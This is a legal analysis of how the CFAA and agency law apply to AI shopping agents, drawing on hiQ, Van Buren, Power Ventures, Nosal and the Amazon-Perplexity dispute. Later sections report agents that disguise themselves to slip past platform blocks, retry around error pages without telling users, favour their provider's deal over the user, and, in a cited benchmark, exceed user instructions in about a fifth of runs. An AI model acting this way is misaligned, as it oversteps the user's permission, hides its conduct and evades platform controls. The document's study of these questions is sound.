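In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit applied the gates test to pages that anyone can see. hiQ copied information from public LinkedIn profiles with automated software and sold employers analyses of their workforces. LinkedIn demanded that it stop. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019, the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and in 2022 it came to the same conclusion. It distinguished three kinds of computer:

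1. computers open to the general public, for which nobody needs permission,
2. computers that require permission, where the person has it,
3. computers that require permission, where the person doesn't have it.

Under the Ninth Circuit's opinion in hiQ v. LinkedIn, a person can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) only by entering a computer, or a part of one, that requires authorization they have not been given. A server that shows pages to anyone with a web browser requires no authorization and "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place", as EFF quotes the opinion.

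In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the lawyer Zefang Wu notes that LinkedIn's systems detected and blocked roughly 95 million automated scraping attempts a day. The court still treated the profiles as public. Blocking bots evidently does not make a page private if any person can still view it.

*hiQ* has limits as a precedent. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it only needed to find that hiQ had raised serious questions. hiQ's success under the CFAA also didn't protect it from other claims, and it settled after the trial court found later in 2022 that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

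### Forbidden tools and borrowed passwords

AI agents usually get into an account with permission from someone allowed to use it, so two decisions about permitted data are closer to their situation than *hiQ* is.

Rimini Street, the defendant in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), sold technical support to companies that had licensed Oracle's software. It had a right to Oracle's support materials through these customers, but it downloaded the materials with automated tools, a method Oracle's terms of use banned. Wu reports that the Ninth Circuit found no violation of California's CDAFA, because someone who is generally allowed to take data doesn't break that statute by taking it in a forbidden way.

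This is close to the case of an AI agent that fetches an order history, with a customer in place of the licensee. But the decision interpreted state law and came before *Van Buren*. It also concerned a ban in Oracle's terms, so it doesn't settle cases where a platform enforces its ban with code.

In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled on a lawsuit by NRA, a debt collection company, against two former employees, Durenleau and Badaczewski. According to FBT Gibbons' *Third Circuit Aligns with the Supreme Court's Limit*, Badaczewski borrowed Durenleau's login to the company network and emailed Durenleau a spreadsheet of passwords that Durenleau had created. Both employees had broken the company's computer rules. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) reports the court's holding that employees with legitimate access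 to a company's systems do not violate the CFAA by breaking its policies unless there is "evidence of code-based hacking". The court noted that employers can still sue on other grounds, including breach of contract, fraud and negligence.

The law firm Proskauer reports that the Third Circuit slightly amended its opinion in October 2025 and refused to rehear the case. In December, NRA asked Justice Alito to suspend the ruling. In its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025), NRA complained that the court had ruled out every claim against current employees based on workplace computer policies, and separately objected to the court's treatment of Badaczewski's use of Durenleau's password.

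The phrase "code-based hacking" nearly answers the question in footnote 8, at least for workplaces. For AI agents, the shared password is more interesting, because Badaczewski used someone else's credentials with that person's agreement and against the computer owner's rules, much as an AI agent does. The comparison fails in one respect, because Badaczewski was an employee with her own legitimate access, and a provider such as Perplexity has no comparable standing with Amazon.

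### Public pages and logged-in accounts

Under *hiQ*, an AI agent that compares the prices of coffee filters on a shop's public product pages meets no gate, and a ban on AI agents in the shop's terms does not create one. The ACLU cites *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), in which a federal trial court compared automated collection of web pages to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. The comparison works for access, but a tape recorder puts no load on the speaker, while thousands of AI agents could slow a shop's website. If they did, the shop might have a claim under the CFAA's damage provisions.

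If a page can be read without logging in, it shouldn't matter whether the customer is logged in when the AI agent reads it. EFF argues that a login the page doesn't require cannot make the page private. Otherwise, a stranger would have been allowed to read a LinkedIn profile that a logged-in member was not.

The order history is different because the shop shows it only after a login, but the customer has a valid password. A customer who sends an AI agent when the terms forbid it breaks a rule about how to use an account that is open to them. *Nosal I* and *Rimini* suggest that this is not a CFAA violation, and *Van Buren* supports them without quite deciding the point. A platform could still argue, relying on footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, that its terms close the account to anyone using an AI agent. This argument would probably fail, for the reason EFF gives about reworded rules.

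The News/Media Alliance emphasises that Perplexity obtained account details, shopping histories, addresses and payment information that Amazon shows only to logged-in users. This proves that Amazon restricted access to the information, but not that access was blocked in this case, because the account holders could log in whenever they liked. The argument works only if Perplexity, rather than the user, was the one accessing the accounts, which the Ninth Circuit later rejected on the facts before it.

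Kerr has asked whether every account is a private space under the CFAA. In June 2026, before the Ninth Circuit ruled, he wrote in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA* that earlier cases involved logins to private messages or a sensitive database. Many online shops instead use accounts to build customer profiles so that they can target advertisements, offer discounts or calculate shipping. Kerr thought an important issue in Amazon's case was whether a username and password used for those limited purposes creates a gate at all.

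A single shop account can contain both private pages and pages that are hardly private. A stored address and a list of past purchases are private by most people's standards, and an intruder who read them would be doing what the CFAA is meant to prevent. A product page that shows the customer's name and a member's discount is hardly private. A court that took Kerr's question seriously would therefore have to look at the particular pages an AI agent opened. The same question applies to news sites that let anyone read an article after entering an email address. Such a registration wall identifies readers but keeps almost nobody out. *hiQ* associates permission requirements with information that the general public can't view, so a free registration wall is a weaker gate than a paid subscription, even if both require a password.

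### A block aimed at the AI agent

A shop that doesn't want to rely on its terms of service can try to detect AI agents and show them an error page. Amazon blocked Comet this way, and the block worked at first. The customer's password still works, and the customer can open the same order history in an ordinary browser. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes, the Ninth Circuit's ruling was about who accessed Amazon, so lawyers still disagree about whether such a block is a gate.

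The wording of footnote 8 in Van Buren helps the platforms. The justices left open whether the test depends only on technological limits or also on contracts, which suggests that technological limits count either way. An error page is a technological limit, and a shop that returns one refuses the request, whereas Van Buren's department let his search through and relied on a written rule. The shop also doesn't have to prove what anyone intended to do with the information.

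Publishers have a commercial reason to want this protection. According to the News/Media Alliance, advertisers want to know that they are reaching people, and publishers' affiliate links earn money only when people follow them and buy something. A subscriber's AI agent that reads an article and returns a summary may not show the ads to a person or lead to a purchase. The Alliance told the Ninth Circuit that if Perplexity could get around technical barriers, publishers would lose a critical tool for dealing with unauthorised bots. That would be a serious loss, although a publisher can also cancel the subscriber's account.

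Wu takes the opposite view. He argues that Amazon's block targeted the software, not the customer's credentials, which remained valid. The customer still had access, and Amazon objected only to the customer's choice of tool. Wu calls such a restriction "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". Breaking a rule against AI agents would not be a crime, so, on this argument, Amazon should not be able to make it one by enforcing the rule in code.

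Footnote 8 of *Van Buren* left open whether contracts and policies can limit access. Wu goes too far in suggesting that it left open the question of software blocks, since the footnote's phrase "code-based" describes Amazon's block quite well. He concedes that his argument rests on the Court's general account of the statute, not on any holding about software-specific restrictions.

Footnote 9 gives Wu better support. If a gate is a check on credentials, a system that accepts the customer's password and then rejects the customer's browser has already opened the gate. Kerr's version of the test leads to the same result, because it protects barriers that limit which users get access, and this barrier limits which programs do. *hiQ* helps Wu less than it may seem to, because LinkedIn's bot blocking didn't create a gate on public pages, while an order history is already behind one. The platform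 would argue that it is only deciding what that gate lets through.

The consequences also favour a narrow rule. Some websites tell visitors to switch to a supported browser, and others refuse to show a page until the visitor turns off an ad blocker. People get around such checks by changing a setting, which might be a federal crime if every check counted as a gate. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports a related argument from Perplexity's appeal, that the injunction would let platforms use criminal statutes against competing technology that their users choose to install.

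A court might treat a block differently for local and cloud AI agents. With a local agent, the user is probably the one accessing the shop and can still do so in another browser, so there is a strong argument that the block only restricts the choice of tool. With a cloud agent, the shop may refuse every request from the provider's network addresses. If the provider counts as the one accessing the shop, the block excludes it completely, and it has no account of its own to use instead. The choice-of-tool argument is then weaker, unless the provider can rely on the customer's permission.

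### AI agents that hide what they are

An AI agent may get past a block by looking like something else, either because it doesn't identify itself or because it actively evades detection. Most of the local AI agents that Wang and colleagues tested looked like ordinary browsers because they ran in one. Judges are likely to have less sympathy for a provider that learns of a block and deliberately changes its software to defeat it.

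Deception can't turn a limit on access into a gate. A customer who lies to a shop assistant about using a price comparison app has not broken into the shop. Wu says much the same about Perplexity's alleged disguise, which he sees as a way to continue the shopping tasks that users had requested. If the block is a gate, however, the disguise gets the visitor past it and is good evidence that the visitor knew about the refusal.

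The News/Media Alliance argues that credentials a bot obtains by misidentifying itself do not count as authorization. This makes sense if an AI agent registers a new account by claiming to be a person, because the site then issues the password under a false belief. It makes less sense if the agent only uses an account that the customer opened honestly.

Courts have occasionally addressed users who disguise their traffic to get around a block. In 2013, a federal trial court in California let Craigslist pursue a CFAA claim against 3Taps, which had used other network addresses to get around a block after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. That ruling is doubtful after *hiQ* because Craigslist's classified advertisements were public. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit remarked in a footnote that getting around a block on a network address doesn't by itself make access unauthorized, because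 the user may never notice the block or may assume it was meant for a housemate who shares the connection. Users of AI agents are more likely to miss a block, since the software may meet an error page, try another route and finish the task without telling them about the error.

Before the Ninth Circuit's decision, the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* predicted that Amazon would probably win and probably should, based on the trial judge's findings that Perplexity had continued after the letter and deliberately evaded Amazon's technical measures. But it argued that the CFAA was the wrong law for the dispute, because Amazon's real interests were in property and contract. Amazon also sued under § 1030(a)(4), the CFAA's fraud provision. That provision also requires unauthorised access, so even when an AI agent disguises itself, the platform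 still has to show that bypassing its block made the access unauthorised.

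## Whether the user's permission or the platform's decides

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to reorder coffee filters from a shop that has told the agent's provider not to access its site. If the customer counts as the one accessing the site, as the Ninth Circuit found with Comet, the shop's refusal matters less because the customer has a valid account. If the provider does, which is more likely with a cloud AI agent, a court must decide whether the customer's permission is enough. Courts have mostly sided with the computer's owner when a person or company logged in with someone else's password.

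### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), which lawyers call *Power Ventures* after the company Vachani founded. Power ran a website that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. According to *Catching Up on Ninth Circuit CFAA Jurisprudence (Internet Law Casebook Excerpt)* on Eric Goldman's blog, Power's automated scripts used users' login details, at their request, to sign in to their Facebook accounts and download or upload material. Facebook had an approved channel for such services, Facebook Connect, but Power did not use it.

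In December 2008, Power offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought 100 new friends to its site. If a user clicked a button labelled "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status update on the user's Facebook profile, and Facebook's system often then sent messages to the user's friends. More than 60,000 emails promoting Power went out through Facebook.

Facebook learned of the campaign on 1 December and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also asked Power to join Facebook Connect and blocked Power's network address. Power switched to other addresses and continued until late January. Its chief executive had written to colleagues that they should expect a block and turn it into "a national battle that gets us huge attention".

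The appeals court found that Power had at least arguable permission before the letter, because a user who clicked the button had done something like letting a friend log on to an email account. But it ruled that once Facebook revoked that permission in the letter, the users' consent was no longer enough, and Power's continued access violated both the CFAA and California's CDAFA.

The court explained this with the example of someone who gets the key to a friend's safe deposit box to borrow some jewellery, but arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank throws them out and bans them from returning. Having the key doesn't entitle them to come back, because the friend controls only the box, and entering the building requires the bank's permission. Similarly, Power needed permission both from Facebook's users, who controlled their data and pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on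 its servers.

The court's rule does not require the bank to have a reason as good as the shotgun. A bank could also ban a customer's messenger because the bank ran a competing courier service. Owners of buildings can usually turn people away for reasons like that. For a website, the rule lets the platform veto any outsider who enters a user's account, and makes it a crime to ignore the veto.

The trial court originally awarded Facebook more than $3 million across all its claims. The Ninth Circuit rejected one of those claims, under an anti-spam law, and told the trial court to calculate damages only for the period after the letter. An update to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016) reports that Facebook then received almost $80,000 for the cost of blocking Power and negotiating with it. Facebook also won a permanent injunction, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both in 2019.

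### What it takes to withdraw permission

The court had to reconcile this result with *Nosal I*, in which it had refused to treat breaches of a computer owner's rules as crimes. It drew two rules from its earlier cases. A person can violate the CFAA by accessing a computer without any permission, or after the owner has explicitly revoked it. Breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", is not a violation. The distinction rests largely on notice, since few people read terms of use, whereas Facebook had written to Power individually, warned that it might have broken the law, and made clear that it could no longer access Facebook's computers.

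The Ninth Circuit acknowledged in a footnote that the two rules could conflict, for example if a website's terms automatically revoke permission to use the site from anyone who breaks them. The court declined to decide what effect such a term would have.

A dispute from September 2026 comes close to that question. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and according to Constantin, customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The popup gives customers clear notice, which terms of use rarely do. But the quoted warning is about the AI agent and does not close the customer's account, so it is weak evidence that the customer's own permission has ended. Amazon had also asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. That request is more like Facebook's letter, and it would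 matter if a court found that Meta itself accessed the store.

A platform can end a customer's permission by closing the account. In Kerr's view, a breach of the terms gives the platform a reason to do this, but the customer keeps permission until the platform closes the account and tells them. Whether the customer may then open a new account depends on the message the ban conveyed. A customer banned for using an AI agent could open another account and shop by hand if the message was "don't do that", but not if it was "go away and never come back".

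Wu notes that Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who direct AI agents in breach of those terms. Nothing in the court record suggests that Amazon has done this to anyone for using Comet. It has a commercial reason not to, since closing accounts would lose it customers.

*Power Ventures* was decided before *Van Buren*, which left unclear whether a platform can end authorization by sending a letter. LinkedIn's letter to hiQ did not make public profiles private. For pages behind a login, *Power Ventures* still binds trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, because the August ruling on Comet did not overrule it. Amazon complained in its rehearing petition that the panel had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026).

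### Shared passwords and browser extensions

The Ninth Circuit decided the second appeal in David Nosal's case, known as *Nosal II*, a week before it first ruled in *Power Ventures*. Korn/Ferry, a recruitment firm, had cancelled the logins of Nosal and two colleagues who left to work with him on a competing business. The colleagues kept searching the firm's database with the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to let them use it. The court upheld Nosal's conviction two to one, holding that only Korn/Ferry could give former employees permission, so the assistant's consent did not count.

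Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting, saw this as a case about password sharing and feared that the ruling would make criminals of ordinary people. The majority replied that the facts were very different from asking a spouse to log in to an email account and print a boarding pass. An AI agent that orders coffee filters is more like the spouse, since it runs an errand the account holder wants done. After a cease-and-desist letter, however, the agent's provider resembles Nosal's colleagues in that the computer's owner has barred it from access.

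A shopper arguably has a better claim than the assistant to let others use their account, because the shopper holds it for their own benefit, while the assistant's account existed for the employer's. But the accounts in *Power Ventures* were also personal, and the users' consent did not protect Power from liability.

*Meta v. BrandTotal*, which the Ninth Circuit considered the closest precedent for Comet, suggests a way to avoid the conflict. BrandTotal paid people to install browser extensions that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook. Where an extension only collected data already on the user's computer, BrandTotal had no access for Meta to revoke, and the user's permission was enough for the CFAA. This reasoning doesn't help a shopping AI agent much, because the agent has to request new pages.

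### Kerr's test for borrowed passwords

In 2016, Kerr proposed a rule that would give some weight to both the account holder's permission and the computer owner's. By issuing an account, the owner gives access to the account holder, who may let a legal agent use the account on their behalf. Anyone who uses the password for their own purposes would be treated like someone who guessed or stole it.

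Kerr illustrated permitted password sharing with a Gmail account set up to receive students' assignments. Kerr gave an assistant the password and asked for the assignments to be collected. Because the assistant was acting for Kerr, the assistant had Kerr's full permission to open the account.

*United States v. Rich* (2015) involved LendingTree, a financial services company that charged customers for access to information on its website. Brian Rich paid an employee of one customer for that customer's login and used the site without paying LendingTree. Under Kerr's test, the employee's consent did not authorize Rich's access, because he was acting for himself rather than for the customer.

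Kerr took the underlying idea from the law of physical trespass. In *Douglas v. Humble Oil*, a business owner gave an employee a house key so the employee could feed the pets. The employee later used the key to enter for another reason, and the court held that this was trespass.

Kerr argued that the account holder's power to share needs some limit, because otherwise anyone the owner admitted could admit everyone else. But Kerr gave no weight to terms that forbid password sharing, for the same reason that other terms of use do not control authorization.

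With AI agents, the test has to apply to the provider, because software can't be a legal agent. The test fits imperfectly, since a provider may know nothing about a particular order and may never have agreed to act for the user. A court could still ask whether the login served the account holder or somebody else. An order for coffee filters would pass easily. Power's conduct is harder to judge. Combining people's contacts on one page served the users, but the $100 promotion mainly served Power, even though users had agreed to it and might win money.

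Kerr's test also doesn't settle what happens when a platform leaves the user's account open but tells one helper to stay out, as Facebook did to Power and Amazon did to Perplexity.

### Wu's presumption

Wu builds on Kerr's test and would give the platform's objection much less weight. He proposes that courts presume a provider inherits the user's permission whenever its AI agent is carrying out the user's task, wherever the browser runs. The platform could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own interests. Otherwise, the access would be authorised to the same extent as if the user had logged in personally.

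Wu finds a model for this in cases on California's wiretapping law. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal trial court treated a vendor that recorded communications as an extension of its client because the vendor did not use the data for its own purposes. Courts have since disagreed about the test. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another trial court asked instead whether the vendor was capable of using the data for itself. Under that test, a provider whose terms let it train models on data its AI agents access would find it harder to qualify as an extension of the user.

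Wu also argues from fair notice. Without the presumption, whether an order was a crime could depend on where the browser ran and whether the platform had objected, facts he says no party can see at the moment of access. This argument is reasonable for most users but less convincing for providers, which know where their browsers run and have read the letters platforms sent them.

The exception comes from an old rule about when employers are liable for their servants. *Joel v. Morison*, an English case from 1834, distinguishes a servant on the master's errand from one who has gone off on a frolic. A user who orders coffee filters accepts that the provider will process the request on its servers, but doesn't agree to let the provider use the login for its own commercial projects. Suppose the AI agent, while signed in to place the order, also copied the members' prices of 500 other products for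 a database its provider sells. The provider could not rely on the user's permission for those page views.

This exception may seem to conflict with *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court held that an improper purpose does not make access unauthorised. Wu could reply that Van Buren had permission directly from the department that employed him, while a provider only borrows its user's permission. A borrowed permission can be limited to a purpose, like the key for feeding the pets. The distinction is reasonable, but it would again require courts to investigate why someone opened a page, which the gates test was meant to avoid.

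Cases where the provider has mixed motives would be harder to decide. A provider might earn a commission from the shop its AI agent picks, so the visit serves both the user and the provider. Or it might take a screenshot to complete the order and later use it to train a model. In that case, the access was for the user and only the later use was for the provider. Wu would leave much of what providers do with data to privacy and consumer protection law, but he does not say how much self-interest it takes before the provider is acting for itself rather than for the user.

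### The instruction the platform never sees

Under Wu's presumption, authorization depends on what the user asked for, but the platform receives only the agent's requests. If an AI agent opens twenty pages of a customer's order history, the customer may have asked it to add up a year's spending, or the agent's provider may be collecting data. The shop's logs could look the same in either case.

Wu acknowledges the difficulty but says the platform can examine the requests that reach its servers and get other evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. He cites Amazon's engineers, who analysed network traffic and browser data to create a digital fingerprint of Comet. A fingerprint can identify the software but not its reason for opening a page. Patterns across many accounts would be more useful for that. If thousands of copies of an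 AI agent all opened the same unrelated pages during ordinary purchases, the most likely explanation would be the provider's own interests.

A platform can normally get discovery only after it has sued and alleged facts that make its claim plausible, which it could rarely do from one odd visit. The presumption therefore puts the burden of proof on the party with less information, since the agent's provider is more likely to have a record of what the user typed. A court could reduce this unfairness by making the provider produce its records once the platform had shown a suspicious pattern. Users might not like that, because the records would show the platform what they had asked for.

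### Arguments for and against a platform veto

Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage. Even if Meta is right, a shop has reason to care how other companies store its customers' logins. A leak could lead to fraud in thousands of accounts, and an individual customer is unlikely to have considered that risk before authorizing an agent.

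Platforms have other reasons too, and *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) sets out several. Automated visits can add to server load and weaken fraud detection, which depends partly on noticing when activity in an account stops looking like the customer's. A shop that regularly sees AI agents in its customers' accounts may find it harder to spot a thief's bot.

An AI agent may also expose information about other people. This is a particularly good argument for requiring the platform's permission on social networks, because a user who agrees to share their own page can't agree on behalf of friends whose messages and photographs appear there. For example, Power's promotion reached people who had never clicked its button.

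Advertising is a weaker ground for a veto under the CFAA. An AI agent that goes straight to the coffee filters may skip the sponsored products that a person would have seen. Jones Day reports that Perplexity described Amazon's lawsuit as an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity later told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. The lost income could be substantial, but it does not normally qualify as a loss under the CFAA. A platform could instead charge providers for access or enforce its terms against users.

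A veto would also let a platform favour its own AI agents over its competitors'. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that when Amazon sued Perplexity, it was developing "Buy For Me", which lets people buy other brands' products within Amazon's app. Wu notes that the feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites. He argues that a veto cannot last when every major platform both receives AI agents and sends them out.

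That goes too far. Amazon's position would be consistent if its Buy For Me feature respected other retailers' refusals, and two large platforms could agree to admit each other's agents. A small provider has no platform to open in return, so its users would then lose the option of an AI agent that no platform has an interest in promoting.

Wu also mentions arrangements in which sellers admit AI agents on agreed terms. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, lets agents find products and check out through its own system. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have published a standard that lets merchants sell through AI agents while remaining the seller. Wu takes these arrangements as evidence that the industry can manage without the CFAA. They are also compatible with giving platforms a veto, because a provider that fears a lawsuit has more reason to negotiate.

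### An economic model of delegation rights

Zhang and Xu model the choice between user and platform control. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated helper use privileges the account holder already has. The user can withdraw it at any time, and the helper acts under the user's identity and can do nothing the user could not. The right does not allow a helper to bypass authentication or override access controls. In this respect it is narrower than Wu's presumption, which can still apply when an AI agent disguises itself to get past a block.

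In the model, a user, a provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up preferences and routines, the provider adapts its AI agent to the platform, and the platform spends money on logins, fraud prevention and stability. Zhang and Xu assume that these investments are specific to the relationship and that the parties can't fix them in a contract beforehand. Automated use may also create safety risks for others.

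The parties then divide the gains using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins the group, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Control over access affects how the parties divide the gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated shopping produces gains of $12 when the user, the provider and the platform cooperate. If the platform has a veto, no smaller group can produce anything, so each party gets $4. If the user instead has a protected right to use an AI agent, and the user and provider can produce $6 without the platform, they get $5 each and the platform gets $2.

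The change also affects what the provider builds. Suppose a new feature would add $1 to the gains, whether or not the platform cooperates. The provider would keep about 33 cents of that dollar under the veto, but 50 cents if the user has the protected right. If the feature costs 40 cents to build, the provider will build it only in the second case, even though the $1 gain exceeds the cost in both.

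In the model, users and providers invest less under platform control because they expect the platform to shut them out or demand a larger share once they have spent their money. User control reduces this problem, but the provider then spends too little on making its AI agent safer, because some of the harm the agent causes falls on the platform and other people.

Zhang and Xu therefore favour a compromise they call certified delegation. An AI agent would have to meet verifiable standards, such as having the user's explicit authorization, keeping auditable records, respecting rate limits and collecting little data. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still exclude one that failed the standards. In their simulations, less of the potential gain is lost under this arrangement than under full control by either the platform or the user.

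The simulations use assumed values. They illustrate how the trade-off could work, but they can't show how large the losses are in any actual dispute or whether a certifier could measure safety well enough. In the model, *Power Ventures* is close to platform control, and Wu's presumption is closer to user control. A court interpreting the CFAA could choose between those approaches, but it could hardly set up a certification scheme.

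In the model, the best arrangement also depends on the type of platform. User control is more attractive when most of the value comes from the user's setup and the AI agent's abilities, and platform control when the main concern is other people's privacy or the system's security. An online shop would often have a weaker case for a veto than a social network, but the rule in *Power Ventures* is the same for both.

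## How far a user's instruction reaches

A user who gives an AI agent a task states the result they want but leaves out most of the steps. Someone who says "Order the same coffee filters" would be annoyed if the agent stopped to ask about a delivery slot, but surprised if it applied for the shop's credit card to get a discount. The limits of the user's permission matter to a provider that relies on it, as Kerr's test and Wu's presumption allow, and to a user who wants to complain about what the agent did. Agency law has long dealt with the same problem, because human helpers also get short instructions.

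### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a legal agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct call for and to perform acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Authority to do what the principal directly orders is express, and the rest is implied. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned it. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* uses the example of a mover who stops to buy packing tape, which the job needs, and a lottery ticket, which it doesn't.

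The test is applied from the legal agent's point of view at the time of the act. According to the Restatement's comments, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* quotes, legal agents lack authority for an act if they did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed, that the principal had agreed to it. If the legal agent knows that the principal uses a word in a special sense, that sense governs. Otherwise, a court considers how a reasonable person in the same position would read the words, given the circumstances and the duty to serve the principal. A principal who grants wide discretion has to accept a choice that was reasonable at the time, even if the principal later regrets it.

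Riedl and Desai illustrate this with a document that has to arrive by 10 a.m. The principal sets a limit of $100 and doesn't name a carrier. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75. Choosing UPS would probably be reasonable even though it costs more, because it is within the limit and the Postal Service has had problems recently. Spending $150 would exceed both the limit and the legal agent's authority.

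*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by the same authors, gives a version with no spending limit. An assistant has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, and the principal gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. According to the paper, the assistant probably had implied authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction. Whether the assistant is authorized to spend $150 can therefore depend on what the principal said beforehand.

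The question is harder when a website asks an AI agent to accept its terms, as often happens. In *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), roofers ordered and opened shingles for homeowners, and the packaging carried an agreement. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) notes that the federal appeals court held the homeowners to that agreement, citing the Restatement's comment on incidental acts. Open Casebook gives a contrasting example, in which a legal agent's task is to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller turns out to have bullied the buyer at school, and the purchase contract requires any claims about the bullying to go to private arbitration instead of a court. The legal agent has no authority to sign that contract. In the real case behind one of the book's examples, a tax and estate-planning lawyer likewise had no authority to sign an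 arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. On this reasoning, an AI agent may accept a shop's ordinary conditions of sale for its user, but not a clause about an unrelated injury claim.

An AI agent can make a mistake without exceeding its authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical government department whose AI agent may refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. If the agent pays a refund below that ceiling on a false premise, the payment is still within its authority, and the department can't disown it merely because of the mistake.

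### Why the doctrine fits software imperfectly

*Governing AI Agents* quotes a Restatement comment that treats programs, "at present", as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" rather than as legal agents. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so it would be odd to ask whether a lawnmower that cut down the roses reasonably believed that the job included them. The owner can instead blame the mower's design or their own steering.

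The doctrine also relies on duties that software doesn't have. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires a legal agent to stay within actual authority and comply with lawful instructions. A human assistant who may have to pay for a breach has a reason to call before doing anything drastic. An AI agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it, so someone else has to bear the duty, such as the company that deploys the software.

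The duty of loyalty helps fill gaps in an instruction. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that has to buy an item for less than $500 and finds it at $450 and at $425. It pays $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the price limit, but a human who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the user and the companies that train, host and adapt a model all influence its behaviour. That makes it hard to name one helper whose understanding of the instruction should count.

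A court also cannot question an AI agent about what it understood, as it could a human assistant. The software may produce an explanation, but Cheong and colleagues cite research in which models gave plausible reasons that left out what had influenced their answers. A court would have to infer the AI agent's "reasonable understanding" from the instruction, the context and the record of its actions. If the log shows that the agent clicked a button after the page warned that this would also cancel a second person's plan, the court can ask what a reasonable person would have understood from that page. Saved preferences and earlier messages can supply the special meanings that a human assistant learns from a long-standing employer. This approach keeps the test's reasonableness requirement but drops the requirement of actual belief, so a court can apply it without deciding whether software believes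 anything.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tried to measure how well AI agents stay within a user's instruction. They wrote 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completion and a list of actions the instruction doesn't cover. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the AI agent consult a forum. The instruction covers reading the forum but not posting there from the user's account. The researchers ran four models in several configurations, and the AI agents went beyond the instruction in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Raising the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference.

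AI agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because an agent that is more cautious in a given run might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also refused any out-of-bounds step that an agent proposed, which a distracted person might not do. Still, people would normally expect a human assistant who was unsure about a step to ask.

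### Scholars who would apply agency law anyway

*Governing AI Agents* notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule, and that the Restatement cites only one article for its position and omits earlier work against it. The paper quotes Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law already expects legal agents to use discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions. It also quotes John Fischer, who argued that if someone uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. In a related argument, summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay note that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A court could perhaps attribute a reasonable understanding to software in the same way.

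Simon Chesterman, whom *Governing AI Agents* also quotes, makes a practical objection. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the legal agent's actual or apparent authority, and the doctrine relies on the legal agent being responsible for them instead. If the agent is software, there may be nobody to hold responsible when it exceeds that authority.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) avoids this difficulty by treating the customer as the principal and the provider as the legal agent, since a company can agree to act for someone, owe duties and pay damages. But not every provider will agree to this, and Cheong and colleagues note that users have no contract with most of the companies that shape an AI agent's behaviour. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, accepts that current agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents, but would adapt those tools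 instead of abandoning them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

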